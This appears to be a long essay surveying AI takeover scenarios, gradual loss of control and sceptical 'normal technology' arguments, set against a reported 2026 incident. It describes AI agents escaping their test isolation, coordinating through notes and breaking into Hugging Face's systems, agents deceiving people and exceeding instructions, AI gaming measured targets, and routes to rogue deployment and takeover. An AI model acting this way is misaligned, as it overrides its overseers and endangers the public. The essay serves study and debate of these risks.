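METR had examined the danger of rogue deployments a few months before the attack. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models. It published the results on 19 May, a week after the first agent left a note for others in OpenAI's systems.

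METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that agents could complete some software projects that would take experts weeks, but were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. They often deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish a hard task. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

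The events of July fit this assessment fairly well. Agents got much further than anyone at OpenAI had intended, but the company began shutting down their tests as soon as it understood what was happening. The agents never had to evade a determined search, so the incident is weak evidence about whether they could have.

METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. Cotra wrote in August that leading agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden rogue deployment within six months. To her, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating of early 2026 to a full takeover. She was comparing how ambitious, cooperative and deceptive the agents were, so the figure doesn't mean that half the practical obstacles are gone. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that AI agents have already broken out of their test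 environments and into other people's systems. Hidden infiltration of a company is still hypothetical, as is full escape, in which an AI keeps running where its developers cannot switch it off.

AI models' ability to break into networks has improved very quickly since July. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tests on the institute's hardest simulated company network. Both models broke in without human help in every completed run, although the designers had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, never succeeded. The institute reported the first success by any model on a small, weakly defended network as recently as April.

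The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, the models' safeguards were off and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The fastest of its 12 successful runs took a little over five hours and about $50 of computing power. At that price, an AI that had escaped could afford to attack many networks at once. But the test only measured breaking in, and Christiano's scenario also requires agents to stay hidden for months while people look for them.

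### From the data centre to the real world

An AI trained entirely in a data centre might be brilliant at software and mathematics but poor at dealing with soldiers, voters or unfamiliar machines. Christiano does not think this would protect people for long, because he expects a superintelligence to be very good at learning from experience in the real world. It could start with a rough understanding of situations it had not practised in training and correct that understanding as it went along.

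The July attack partly supports both sides. The agents handled real computer systems that nobody had prepared for them, and found flaws that the systems' owners did not know about. But they also spent days trying to get round a check that did not exist, because they had read about it in a paper. That mistake did them little harm, whereas an AI planning a coup might not get a second chance if it misjudged how a general would react. It could practise on smaller deceptions first, though each failed attempt might give it away.

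Jake Steckler, a former company commander in the US Army, makes a more practical objection in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026). Most military equipment is offline, physically guarded and operated by people. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons, and thinks AI agents could have disabled almost none of it even if they had controlled the internet and the power grid. Today's "AI-enabled" drones still need crews to launch them. The armed forces also replace equipment slowly, and American nuclear command systems used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

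Steckler lists three ways an AI might defeat a military: seize its weapons, build its own, or persuade or threaten its leaders into standing down. He thinks each would require several unlikely things to happen, which together are very improbable. But the obstacles are not fully independent, because an AI that controlled a leading AI company could use the company's research to get better at everything that came afterwards.

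His evidence is strongest against the first two routes, which depend on machines that do not yet exist in large numbers, but Christiano's scenario relies more on the third. Offline tanks are little use to a government that cannot decide whom to fight, or whose orders soldiers no longer trust. But officials could order the power cut to a few large data centres without understanding everything that was happening. The AI would have to spread widely before anyone gave that order, or persuade people that obeying it would do more harm than good. Nobody has tested whether an AI could manipulate a government on this scale, and this is the least supported step in the scenario.

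### When economic change no longer comes first

In 2018 Christiano expected years of very fast economic growth before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. In a 2021 AXRP interview, he described people losing control after delegating work to something like 100 billion AI employees. By then the AI systems would collectively be much more powerful than humans, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, human or AI, would oppose going back.

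In the 2026 scenario, the important delegation to AI happens inside one or two companies. AI could take over their research, their security and finally the companies themselves while most of the economy looked much as it does now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. That is fair as far as the forces involved, since Christiano always expected AI to speed up its own development. But the order of events has changed, and so has the warning people could expect. A four-year economic boom would have been obvious, and governments would have had years of experience with powerful AI before they faced the worst danger.

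Christiano had never ruled out the faster course, and he thought it would be very likely if AI-assisted research started suddenly. Instead, AI's help with coding and experiments has grown gradually over several years, yet capabilities have still outpaced the wider economy.

The shorter path also makes the last step harder for the AI. In Cotra's account, governments and militaries may depend completely on AI by the time it seizes power. They are unlikely to become that dependent within six to twelve months, for the reasons Steckler gives. An AI that acted in 2027 would face a less prepared government, but weapons, power stations and data centres would still need people to run them.

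## Gradual loss of control in an automated economy

In the Sable story and in AI 2027, the AI needs human workers until robots can replace them, and it has to deceive people in the meantime. In other scenarios, a takeover could happen without any AI planning it. People themselves automate their companies, factories and government offices because each step benefits them, and eventually find that they cannot take back control.

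Paul Christiano described two versions of gradual loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected AI to spread widely through the economy before anything went badly wrong. He wrote that with a fast enough takeoff, the same problems would arise inside an AI company instead, as they do in his 2026 scenario.

### How people could hand over control

In the first part of his essay, Christiano argues that AI trained by trial and error gets good at whatever its developers can measure quickly. Reported crime, for example, is easier to measure than actual crime. A police force that lets AI choose its tactics may see reported crime fall and so let the AI decide more. The streets may really be safer at first, but later the easiest way to lower the figure further may be to discourage complaints and hide the force's failures.

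For a while, people could correct such problems by choosing better measures. As the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to correct the problems, and they would have to judge that AI by measurable results too. They could lose control this way even if no AI sought power. Shareholders might still own the most profitable companies, but AI advisers could mislead them into believing they still influenced the world. A country that slowed automation would fall behind economically and militarily. People would be getting richer for a time, so they might never agree that anything had gone wrong.

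In the second part, some AIs want influence. Such an AI would do well in training, because that would gain it more influence. If people tested whether AIs seemed trustworthy, they would favour the ones best at seeming trustworthy. These AIs could do useful work for years while companies and governments came to depend on them.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) imagines competition between companies driving the process. In his story, software that can manage a company's staff spreads through nearly every industry, and companies that do without it fall behind. Companies that supply materials, buildings and electricity become almost fully automated and trade more and more with one another. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the workers at most of them, and the group needs nothing from outside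 companies. Critch calls this group the "production web". It resembles the self-sufficient AI that Cotra describes, except that companies have built it one profitable step at a time.

Regulators lose track of these companies once they stop using banks run by people. Competition law doesn't help either, because it is based on harm to consumers, and goods have never been cheaper. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are working against human survival, their factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies keep producing until they have used up or destroyed the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

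Critch tells three slow versions of this story. In one, companies automate engineers before managers, and in another, banks automate themselves to avoid losing customers. All three end the same way, and Critch concludes that correcting one AI or shutting down one company would not be enough to prevent this outcome. He compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person soon rejoins them.

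In a comment on the story, Christiano objected that it does not explain why the companies would stop serving their owners. He argued that an AI chief executive that really followed its board's wishes could earn as much as any other, warn the board about where things were heading, and spend the money as the board liked. Critch answered that the board would already have told the AI to act too quickly to consult the board, because rival boards had done the same. Every board would prefer everyone to slow down, but they would have failed to agree on it. The story therefore requires either that the AIs do not quite share their owners' aims, or that the owners cannot agree to slow down even though doing so would save their lives.

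### Whether institutions would still serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to governments and culture. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot function without people. For more than a century, about 60 per cent of American output has gone to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI did all this work, a government could neglect its citizens and still be rich and secure. The paper treats states that live on oil revenue as a partial precedent, because they already depend less on their citizens.

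Culture has had a similar safeguard, since ideas that badly harmed the community holding them tended to disappear with it. AI could keep spreading such ideas no matter how few people were left.

In this account, no human or AI has to intend the loss of control. Companies automate to compete, and governments automate to keep up with other governments. Some remedies also replace one form of the problem with another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to rely for that income on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

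Tom Davidson replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people would lose their wages but keep their property. If AIs could not own anything, all income would go to human owners. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent. AI could also invest people's money for them.

Those investments would have to do about as well as everyone else's, because a gap in returns compounds quickly when growth is fast. Suppose the world's wealth doubled every year, roughly the pace Binder calculates for a fully automated economy, while the wealth that people owned grew by 50 per cent a year. After ten years, people would be 58 times richer, but their share of all wealth would have fallen by 94 per cent. If their wealth grew by 98 per cent a year, their share would fall by only about 10 per cent.

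Jan Kulveit replied in a comment on Davidson's post that it is difficult to spread investments across an economy while technology is transforming it. His paper gives the example of England's landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. He added that owners rely on the state to enforce their property rights, so the argument about ownership depends on whether governments would keep serving their citizens.

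It is partly reassuring that retired people can live on savings and pensions, with the law protecting them although they no longer work. But the governments that protect them still need other people's work and taxes. Davidson suggests giving everyone investments and letting them spend only the yearly return, so that their income would not depend on yearly political decisions. A later government could still change these rules, so the plan would protect people only while their votes influence what the government does.

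Kulveit pointed out that formal authority can outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. Another reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and Parliament's supporters later overthrew James II. That history looks more like AIs seizing some countries by force and other countries then surrendering peacefully.

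Davidson's best argument is that if AI reliably told the truth, the leaders of the main governments and AI companies could ask it where things were heading, and there are few enough of them to agree on a response. He thinks it much more likely that a small group of people would end up with nearly all the power, which would be terrible for everyone else but not an AI takeover. Kulveit replied that a government's AI would probably serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. If it served a president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship.

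Davidson then tried to defend the argument he was criticising. He imagined customers who preferred flattery, and companies that stopped offering truthful AI on subjects that made them look bad. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it not very likely because employees would have strong reasons to want the truth themselves.

These scenarios also include surprisingly little resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for including the feedback that worsens the loss of control but leaving out the feedback that would slow it. People would organise against AI, and they would react to what they expected it to do as well as to what it had done, much as depositors who fear a sound bank will fail can cause it to fail. Resistance makes an unnoticed, gradual loss of control less likely,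 but it does not necessarily make the outcome safer, because violent conflict could turn a slow loss of control into a fast one.

### How a slow build-up could end quickly

In the second part of *What failure looks like*, AIs that seek influence behave well while people can still replace them, but lose that incentive once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then causes a few systems to fail, which strains others, and soon AIs throughout the economy stop doing what people want. People might also lose control without any visible disaster. Military leaders might give an order, find that nothing happens, and find that their attempts to respond have no effect either.

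Earlier, smaller failures might warn people. But Christiano noted that if people were good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one.

Scott Alexander has written several stories about how people might lose control in the world of Davidson's takeoff model. The model is gradual only compared with Yudkowsky's scenarios, since it predicts significantly superhuman AI within a year of AI being able to do every human job, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the stories, people hand much of the economy to millions of AI assistants, some of which have slightly wrong aims. Alexander compares this to native leaders who invited European powers into their wars. Each side needed a European ally because its enemy had one, and everyone could see what was happening as the Europeans came to own the country.

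The AIs might still leave people alone if they formed many groups with different aims, each relying on the law for protection from the others. Daniel Kokotajlo, who advised Alexander on the stories, gave an outcome like this about a 5 per cent chance. He expected all copies of one company's model to have similar values, which might leave only three to ten groups. They could make treaties with one another and ignore humans. Alexander thought the whole struggle would probably take place within three or four years.

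Critch's fast version of the production web takes even less time. AI agents that arrange business deals have agreements with almost every major company by day 150. By the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day, and they give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. In the second year they build factories that each produce five more a day. If none ran out of materials, one factory would become more than a million in eight days. This ending therefore needs a jump in physical technology almost as large as the one in Yudkowsky's scenarios, though the gifts and business deals do not.

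Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a gradual takeoff could also give one group a decisive strategic advantage. He thought a 30-year lead in technology had probably been enough since the Industrial Revolution. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years might be enough, and leads of that size are fairly common.

He withdrew a central part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), because a lead measured in time shrinks when everyone speeds up. If a company is six months ahead and the whole field starts moving twice as fast, its rivals need only three months to reach where it is now. But if only the company doubles its pace, its rivals will be 18 months behind after a year.

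The risk depends heavily on how much of the progress stays inside one company. Kokotajlo thought that a company responsible for 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace makes this more plausible than it was in 2021, although rivals may have sped up too, and thieves could take the methods to other companies. Kokotajlo expected AIs to take over the company first, and the company then to gain control of the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps dirty tricks rather than war.

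### Signs of a gradual loss of control

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how much governments use it to write laws and run their security forces. Wages could be a misleading sign, because in a simplified model the paper presents, they rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete.

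The problem in the first part of Christiano's essay would show up as a gap between official figures and independent checks. If reported assaults fell while hospitals treated as many assault victims as before, the police's AI might be lowering the reported number rather than preventing violence. The warning sign of a production web would be automated companies that traded mostly with one another and kept accounts no human auditor could follow.

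None of these measures shows directly whether people could take control back. An organisation could test that by having its staff overrule or replace its AI for a week each year and recording what it lost. If it lost more every year, its ability to take control back would be shrinking, even if the AI had never disobeyed anyone.

Some of the clearest evidence in 2026 that people are handing work to AI comes from the AI companies. At Anthropic, for example, Claude leads a fast-growing share of the research under supervision. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July fit the first part of Christiano's essay better than the second, because they were trying to pass a test rather than gain power. Physical production is much further from running without people. A production web would have to replace nearly all of the tens of millions of workers that Cotra thinks AI still depends on.

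## AI as normal technology and the case against a fast takeover

Most takeover scenarios assume that an AI much more capable than people would soon become more powerful than them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They call AI "normal" because they think people can and should stay in control of it, not because they expect its effects to be small. They describe this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

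### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods, such as large language models, from applications, which are products people can use, and from adoption. They later split adoption into two stages, because individuals can learn to use a product long before organisations and laws change to take full advantage of it.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
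| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and new knowledge often requires real-world experiments |
| Applications | Coding agents | Products have to be reliable, and mistakes during testing can be costly |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to work with agents | Habits change slowly |
| Adaptation | Companies write their own software instead of buying it | Institutions, laws and whole industries have to change together |

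Self-driving cars illustrate the limit on applications. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, with better cars collecting better data, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely scale up testing any faster. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Cotra says that developers have to wait for the data and, as a separate source of delay, that people may not want to be test subjects.

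Adaptation is the slowest stage. Factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which did not work well. They needed about 40 years to reorganise factories to take advantage of electricity's ability to go wherever a machine needs it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives the opposing view that a superintelligence could solve such problems itself, by adapting to each organisation and learning on the job.

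Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out in their essay that courts, insurers and hospitals mostly still use decades-old statistics to predict people's behaviour. The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI is adopted. It noted that doctors did not wait for their hospitals to buy a better prediction tool, and cited a survey in which 76 per cent of them used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) cite a different survey, in which only about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. Surveys can apparently support either side, depending on which uses they count.

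The AI Futures Project's better argument is that the twenty years self-driving cars needed cannot be a basic limit, because a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. An AI that learned from as little data as a person does would need far less testing.

### Why they reject a leap to superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think power matters more than intelligence. People today can do far more than their distant ancestors because they have better tools and more knowledge, not better brains. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare AI working alone with people who use AI, and think the people can stay ahead.

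"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that many tasks have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. For example, nobody will predict the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow too quickly. The paper suggests that people are already close to the limit in forecasting political events and in persuading others to act against their own interests, and predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at either.

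The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit on performance should be at the human level. Forecasting improved when researchers identified unusually good forecasters, and again when they found better ways to combine forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI has far surpassed people at chess but think few important tasks resemble chess.

Their case for safety is largely separate from their case for slow economic change. They argue that people can control AI through audits, monitoring and limited permissions even if its aims are wrong, and in 2025 they wrote that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project agrees that these methods are valuable for AI of roughly human ability, but expects them to fail against much more capable AI.

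### Their response to automated research

The 2025 essay discussed AI that improves itself only briefly. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why: they thought the field was nowhere close to it, and that it would not lead to superintelligence because the main obstacles lie outside the AI, such as the time a clinical trial takes. They acknowledged in a footnote that their thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did achieve recursive self-improvement.

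By July 2026 Narayanan was treating self-improvement as a serious possibility. In a conference keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said the normal-technology framework was correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement made AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He also argued that self-improving AI, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence are separate achievements, though people often treat them as one, and that none guarantees any of the others.

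He also pointed out that "self-improvement" could mean very different things. An AI might try thousands of small changes to its design and keep those that worked, which simpler programs have done for years. Or it might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. Narayanan expected early self-improvement to help most where results are easy to check, such as speed and efficiency, and much less with creativity.

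He and Kapoor co-authored Kirgis and colleagues' July study of AI agents doing open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes how the agents failed. They had some impressive ideas but abandoned the most ambitious ones within a day, often after testing them on poor data. When automated reviews found problems, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their well-known views could have influenced the study.

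Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to launch a research organisation that will study these questions. They did so on 10 November, the day Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. They now "take RSI seriously" and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they still think people and organisations will limit how fast society changes, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

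### Experiments and hardware

Other critics of takeover scenarios focus on the physical work a takeover would require. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production, and a new American aircraft carrier took about ten to build and fit out. These critics argue that much of that time goes on tests, specialised equipment and skills people learn only on the job, so a cleverer planner could save only some of it. An AI designing a germ to kill most of humanity would need years of laboratory research, because the germ would have to work the first time. AlphaZero learned by playing games against itself, but science has no equivalent. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without an obvious increase in the pace of discovery.

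The same critics doubt that an AI could lead large numbers of people. Napoleon relied on personal presence as well as intelligence, and an AI that used a human figurehead would depend on that person's loyalty.

Defenders of the scenarios reply that intelligence can partly replace experiments. Someone who knows a video game thoroughly can finish it much faster than a merely good player, without cheating. A superintelligence could start with a million plausible hypotheses and choose experiments that would rule out most of them. It would also need this approach to work for only one of many possible technologies. On leadership, defenders point out that many people in history have ruled through someone else, and that AI systems get a lot of practice talking to people.

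Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns the critics' argument into a simple model. A researcher picks the best untested idea with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the ideas would work, then

chance of picking an idea that works = β + (1 − β)r

Suppose β is 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary researcher, and one idea in ten would work. The superintelligence picks a good idea 91 per cent of the time and the researcher 19 per cent, so the superintelligence needs about a fifth as many tests. Its advantage grows as good ideas become rarer, but it can never exceed ninefold (0.9/0.1). In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser took about 95 times as long to finish when each test took 100 times as long.

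The ninefold limit depends on the score Luuk gives the ordinary researcher. If that score, β, were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the limit would be ninetyfold. The model also assumes that a test takes the same time whoever designs it, so an AI that invented quicker tests or ran thousands at once could exceed the limit. The limit is a good reason to doubt that an AI could develop molecular machines within days, but a much weaker reason to doubt a takeover carried out mainly by computer. Luuk accepts that the delays shrink when the whole route is digital.

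### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is sceptical about timing but takes a fast takeoff much more seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do. In a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo recorded in November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, whereas Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year.

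They disagree mainly about the software feedback loop. Erdil doubts that AI could keep making much better use of the same chips and real-world data for long enough to fit, say, ten years of progress into six months. His two estimates are consistent if AI improves very quickly when this loop works and otherwise has to wait for more chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly after that.

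They also disagree about how AI that greatly outnumbered and outthought people would treat them, and about how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. But both consider the chance of an explosion high enough that governments need a workable plan, and both think the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty.

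### Patel's answers to objections

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed them, expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes to the sceptics that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot edit his videos. He argues that AI could still be very good at AI research, because researchers can measure their progress, for example by how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar game. If AI could fit the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a year, the next models would be better at video editing too.

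One of Patel's readers objected that choosing a good measure is most of the work, and that AI would learn to score well without getting better. Patel answered that real advances tend to improve scores on many measures at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation and also turned out to be good at generating images.

He also commissioned a comparison of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in models' initial training than better designs did. The main gains came from filtering data and generating artificial data, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. But the comparison covers only initial training on public data. Kapoor and Narayanan note that few people foresaw how much later stages of training would depend on good practice environments, so there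 may be other unnoticed bottlenecks.

A clear measure of success does not make a discovery easy, either. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method, and although they had such a measure, those that did not already know the human method still fell far short of it.

A larger panel gave much later dates than Patel for a demanding milestone. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, assuming it happens this century. These forecasts came before the mathematical results and the METR estimate that changed Christiano's mind. One occupation that is hard to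 automate could also delay the milestone for years, while an AI might need to excel at only a few kinds of work to take over.

### Which sceptical predictions held in 2026

Sceptics about AI risk rely on different arguments. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions on the subject, ten speakers argued that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, while only two argued that physical limits would prevent a fast takeover. The events of 2026 weakened the first argument much more than the second.

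The prediction of slow economic change has been fairly accurate. AI did reach people quickly. Anthropic (2025) reported that 40 per cent of American employees used it at work, twice the share in 2023, and that AI had spread as far in two years as the internet did in about five. But Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that many people use it only occasionally, and a study they cited estimated that it was used for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours in 2024. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). This fits Narayanan's account of software engineering, in which writing code was only about a third of the work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result.

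Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting, especially people working in teams. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. But in a separate Metaculus comparison, reported in Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professionals statistically tied with a team of the ten best bots. That result is only just consistent with the prediction, and about a year earlier the professionals had been far ahead. The prediction about persuasion is harder to test, because a realistic experiment would involve trying to talk people into harming themselves.

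Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong, or at least too confident, about two things that matter more for a takeover. The field no longer looks "nowhere close" to self-improvement now that METR thinks AI has helped roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic. Controlling AI has also proved harder than they suggested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped their isolation. OpenAI calculates that its newer monitoring would have caught them in time, so better use of known methods might have been enough. But the company could have built that monitoring before the attack and did not.

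### Whether slow adoption would stop a takeover inside a company

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, and that this gives society time to respond. The July attack is a counterexample, because the model mainly responsible for it had not been released.

They could reply that running a model inside OpenAI is also a kind of deployment. But slow adoption would then offer little protection, because AI companies face little regulation and adopt AI fastest. The AI Futures Project makes this point about its own scenario, which depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces using AI. Even if hospitals take twenty years to adopt AI, that hardly affects how fast an AI company can automate its research. The supply of chips for experiments is a more relevant limit and is central to Erdil's doubts.

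Many of the speed limits in the essay also exist because people insist on safety and permission. Medical trials take years partly to protect patients, and self-driving cars need approval to use public roads. A hostile AI would not seek approval, but it would still face physical delays and any barriers it could not ignore. In Luuk's simulations of a digital setting, the superintelligence's advantage over an ordinary researcher fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold when a tenth of the steps needed slow authorisation, which suggests that such barriers can help. This result assumes that the AI cannot get round the authorisation, but the July agents did get round their isolation.

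Slow adoption would help people most at the end of a takeover, when the AI would still need soldiers, officials and power-station crews to cooperate. But these people would have to recognise the danger first, and slow adoption makes that harder. A government that judged AI by its effect on the economy could see little change until an AI company had already lost control of its AI. The post *ai is not normal technology* also objects that a gradual start does not show AI will keep behaving like past technologies.

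## What the scenarios assume and how intermediate stages change the risk

The nine cases are hard to compare by date because their timelines end at different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes between the point when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, the point when AIs are visibly in charge, and the point when everyone is dead. In AI 2027, people lose control two and a half years before they die. Where possible, the table measures each timeline up to the loss of control.

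| Case | Starting stage | What drives the gains | Time to takeover | Automated production needed? | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | AI that can improve its own program | Self-improvement, new insights, unused hardware | Hours to months | No, molecular machines replace it | Little or none |
| Sable | Expert-level AI that improves with more chips | More copies, money and influence | About six months from release to attack | Only before people die out | Strange events that people blame on others |
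| Davidson's models | AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work | AI research, with or without new chips | No date, but a median of three years to AI that can do all cognitive work | No | Probably trillions of dollars of economic value |
| AI 2027 | Automated coding | Software loop | Three months from the safety team's discovery | Only to survive without people | Good evidence that a committee overrules |
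| Speed-up at Anthropic | AI that helps people do research | AI's help and other causes | No estimate | Not applicable | METR's partly redacted assessment |
| Self-sufficient AI | Research that AI can nearly do alone | Automated research, then robots and chips | Even odds of self-sufficiency by about 2036, with takeover possible earlier | Only to survive without people | Years of visible construction |
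| Christiano's 2026 scenario | AI close to automating AI research | Software loop | 10 to 16 months from the Hugging Face attack | No | Break-ins by AI agents |
| Gradual loss of control | AI in use throughout the economy | Competition and profit | Usually years | Largely, in Critch's version | Small failures and growing dependence |
| Normal technology | Today's AI | Slow adoption and real-world experience | No takeover expected | Not applicable | Accidents as people adopt each product |

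In most of the takeover scenarios, AI needs automated production only to survive without people, so counting robots would give better warning of an attempt to kill everyone than of an attempt to seize power. Most also include some warning that people misread or carry on despite, so the risk depends on how people respond as well as how much time they have.

### An earlier comparison

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven scenarios, including the sudden jump, both parts of Christiano's 2019 essay and Critch's production web. It sorts them by whether AI's abilities jump suddenly, whether one AI or many take over, and how the AIs come to have the wrong goals. It then examines what each scenario assumes about people's decisions, competitive pressure, the AI's abilities and how well short-term fixes work.

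Slow scenarios need different assumptions from fast ones, not simply fewer. In a fast scenario, people have no time to respond, so their failure to do so needs no explanation. In a slow one, people watch AI misbehave for years and keep using it, which is plausible only if they are under strong commercial or military pressure. But the AI needs less ability in a slow scenario, because it can use the factories and drones it already runs. An AI that starts with nothing has to be extraordinarily good at hacking or persuasion.

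Clarke and Martin also thought the danger might be greatest when fixes work for a while. There would be no takeover if fixes always worked, and if they never did, accidents would pile up and people might stop building the systems. When fixes work for a while, each success encourages people to give AI more responsibility, until they build a system that the usual fixes can't correct.

Clarke and Martin's study has two important gaps. It defines a fast scenario by a sudden jump in capability, which leaves little room for a fast takeover through smooth progress. In Christiano's 2026 scenario, people see serious incidents and try to fix them, as in Clarke and Martin's slow scenarios, but they have only months to do it. The study also treats automation as one process and doesn't distinguish between AI taking over research first and taking over production first, though that order determines how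 much an AI with hostile aims would still depend on people.

### How intermediate stages could lower the risk

People can learn more from an AI that misbehaves in realistic ways than from one too weak to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying the dangers of 2023 models to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

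Daniel Kokotajlo doubts that people could learn everything they need this way, because a clever AI might hide its real goals from ordinary tests. On the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he also predicted that developers would have to stop and redo some of their work several times on the way to superintelligence. He therefore thinks making superintelligence safe would probably take more than a year.

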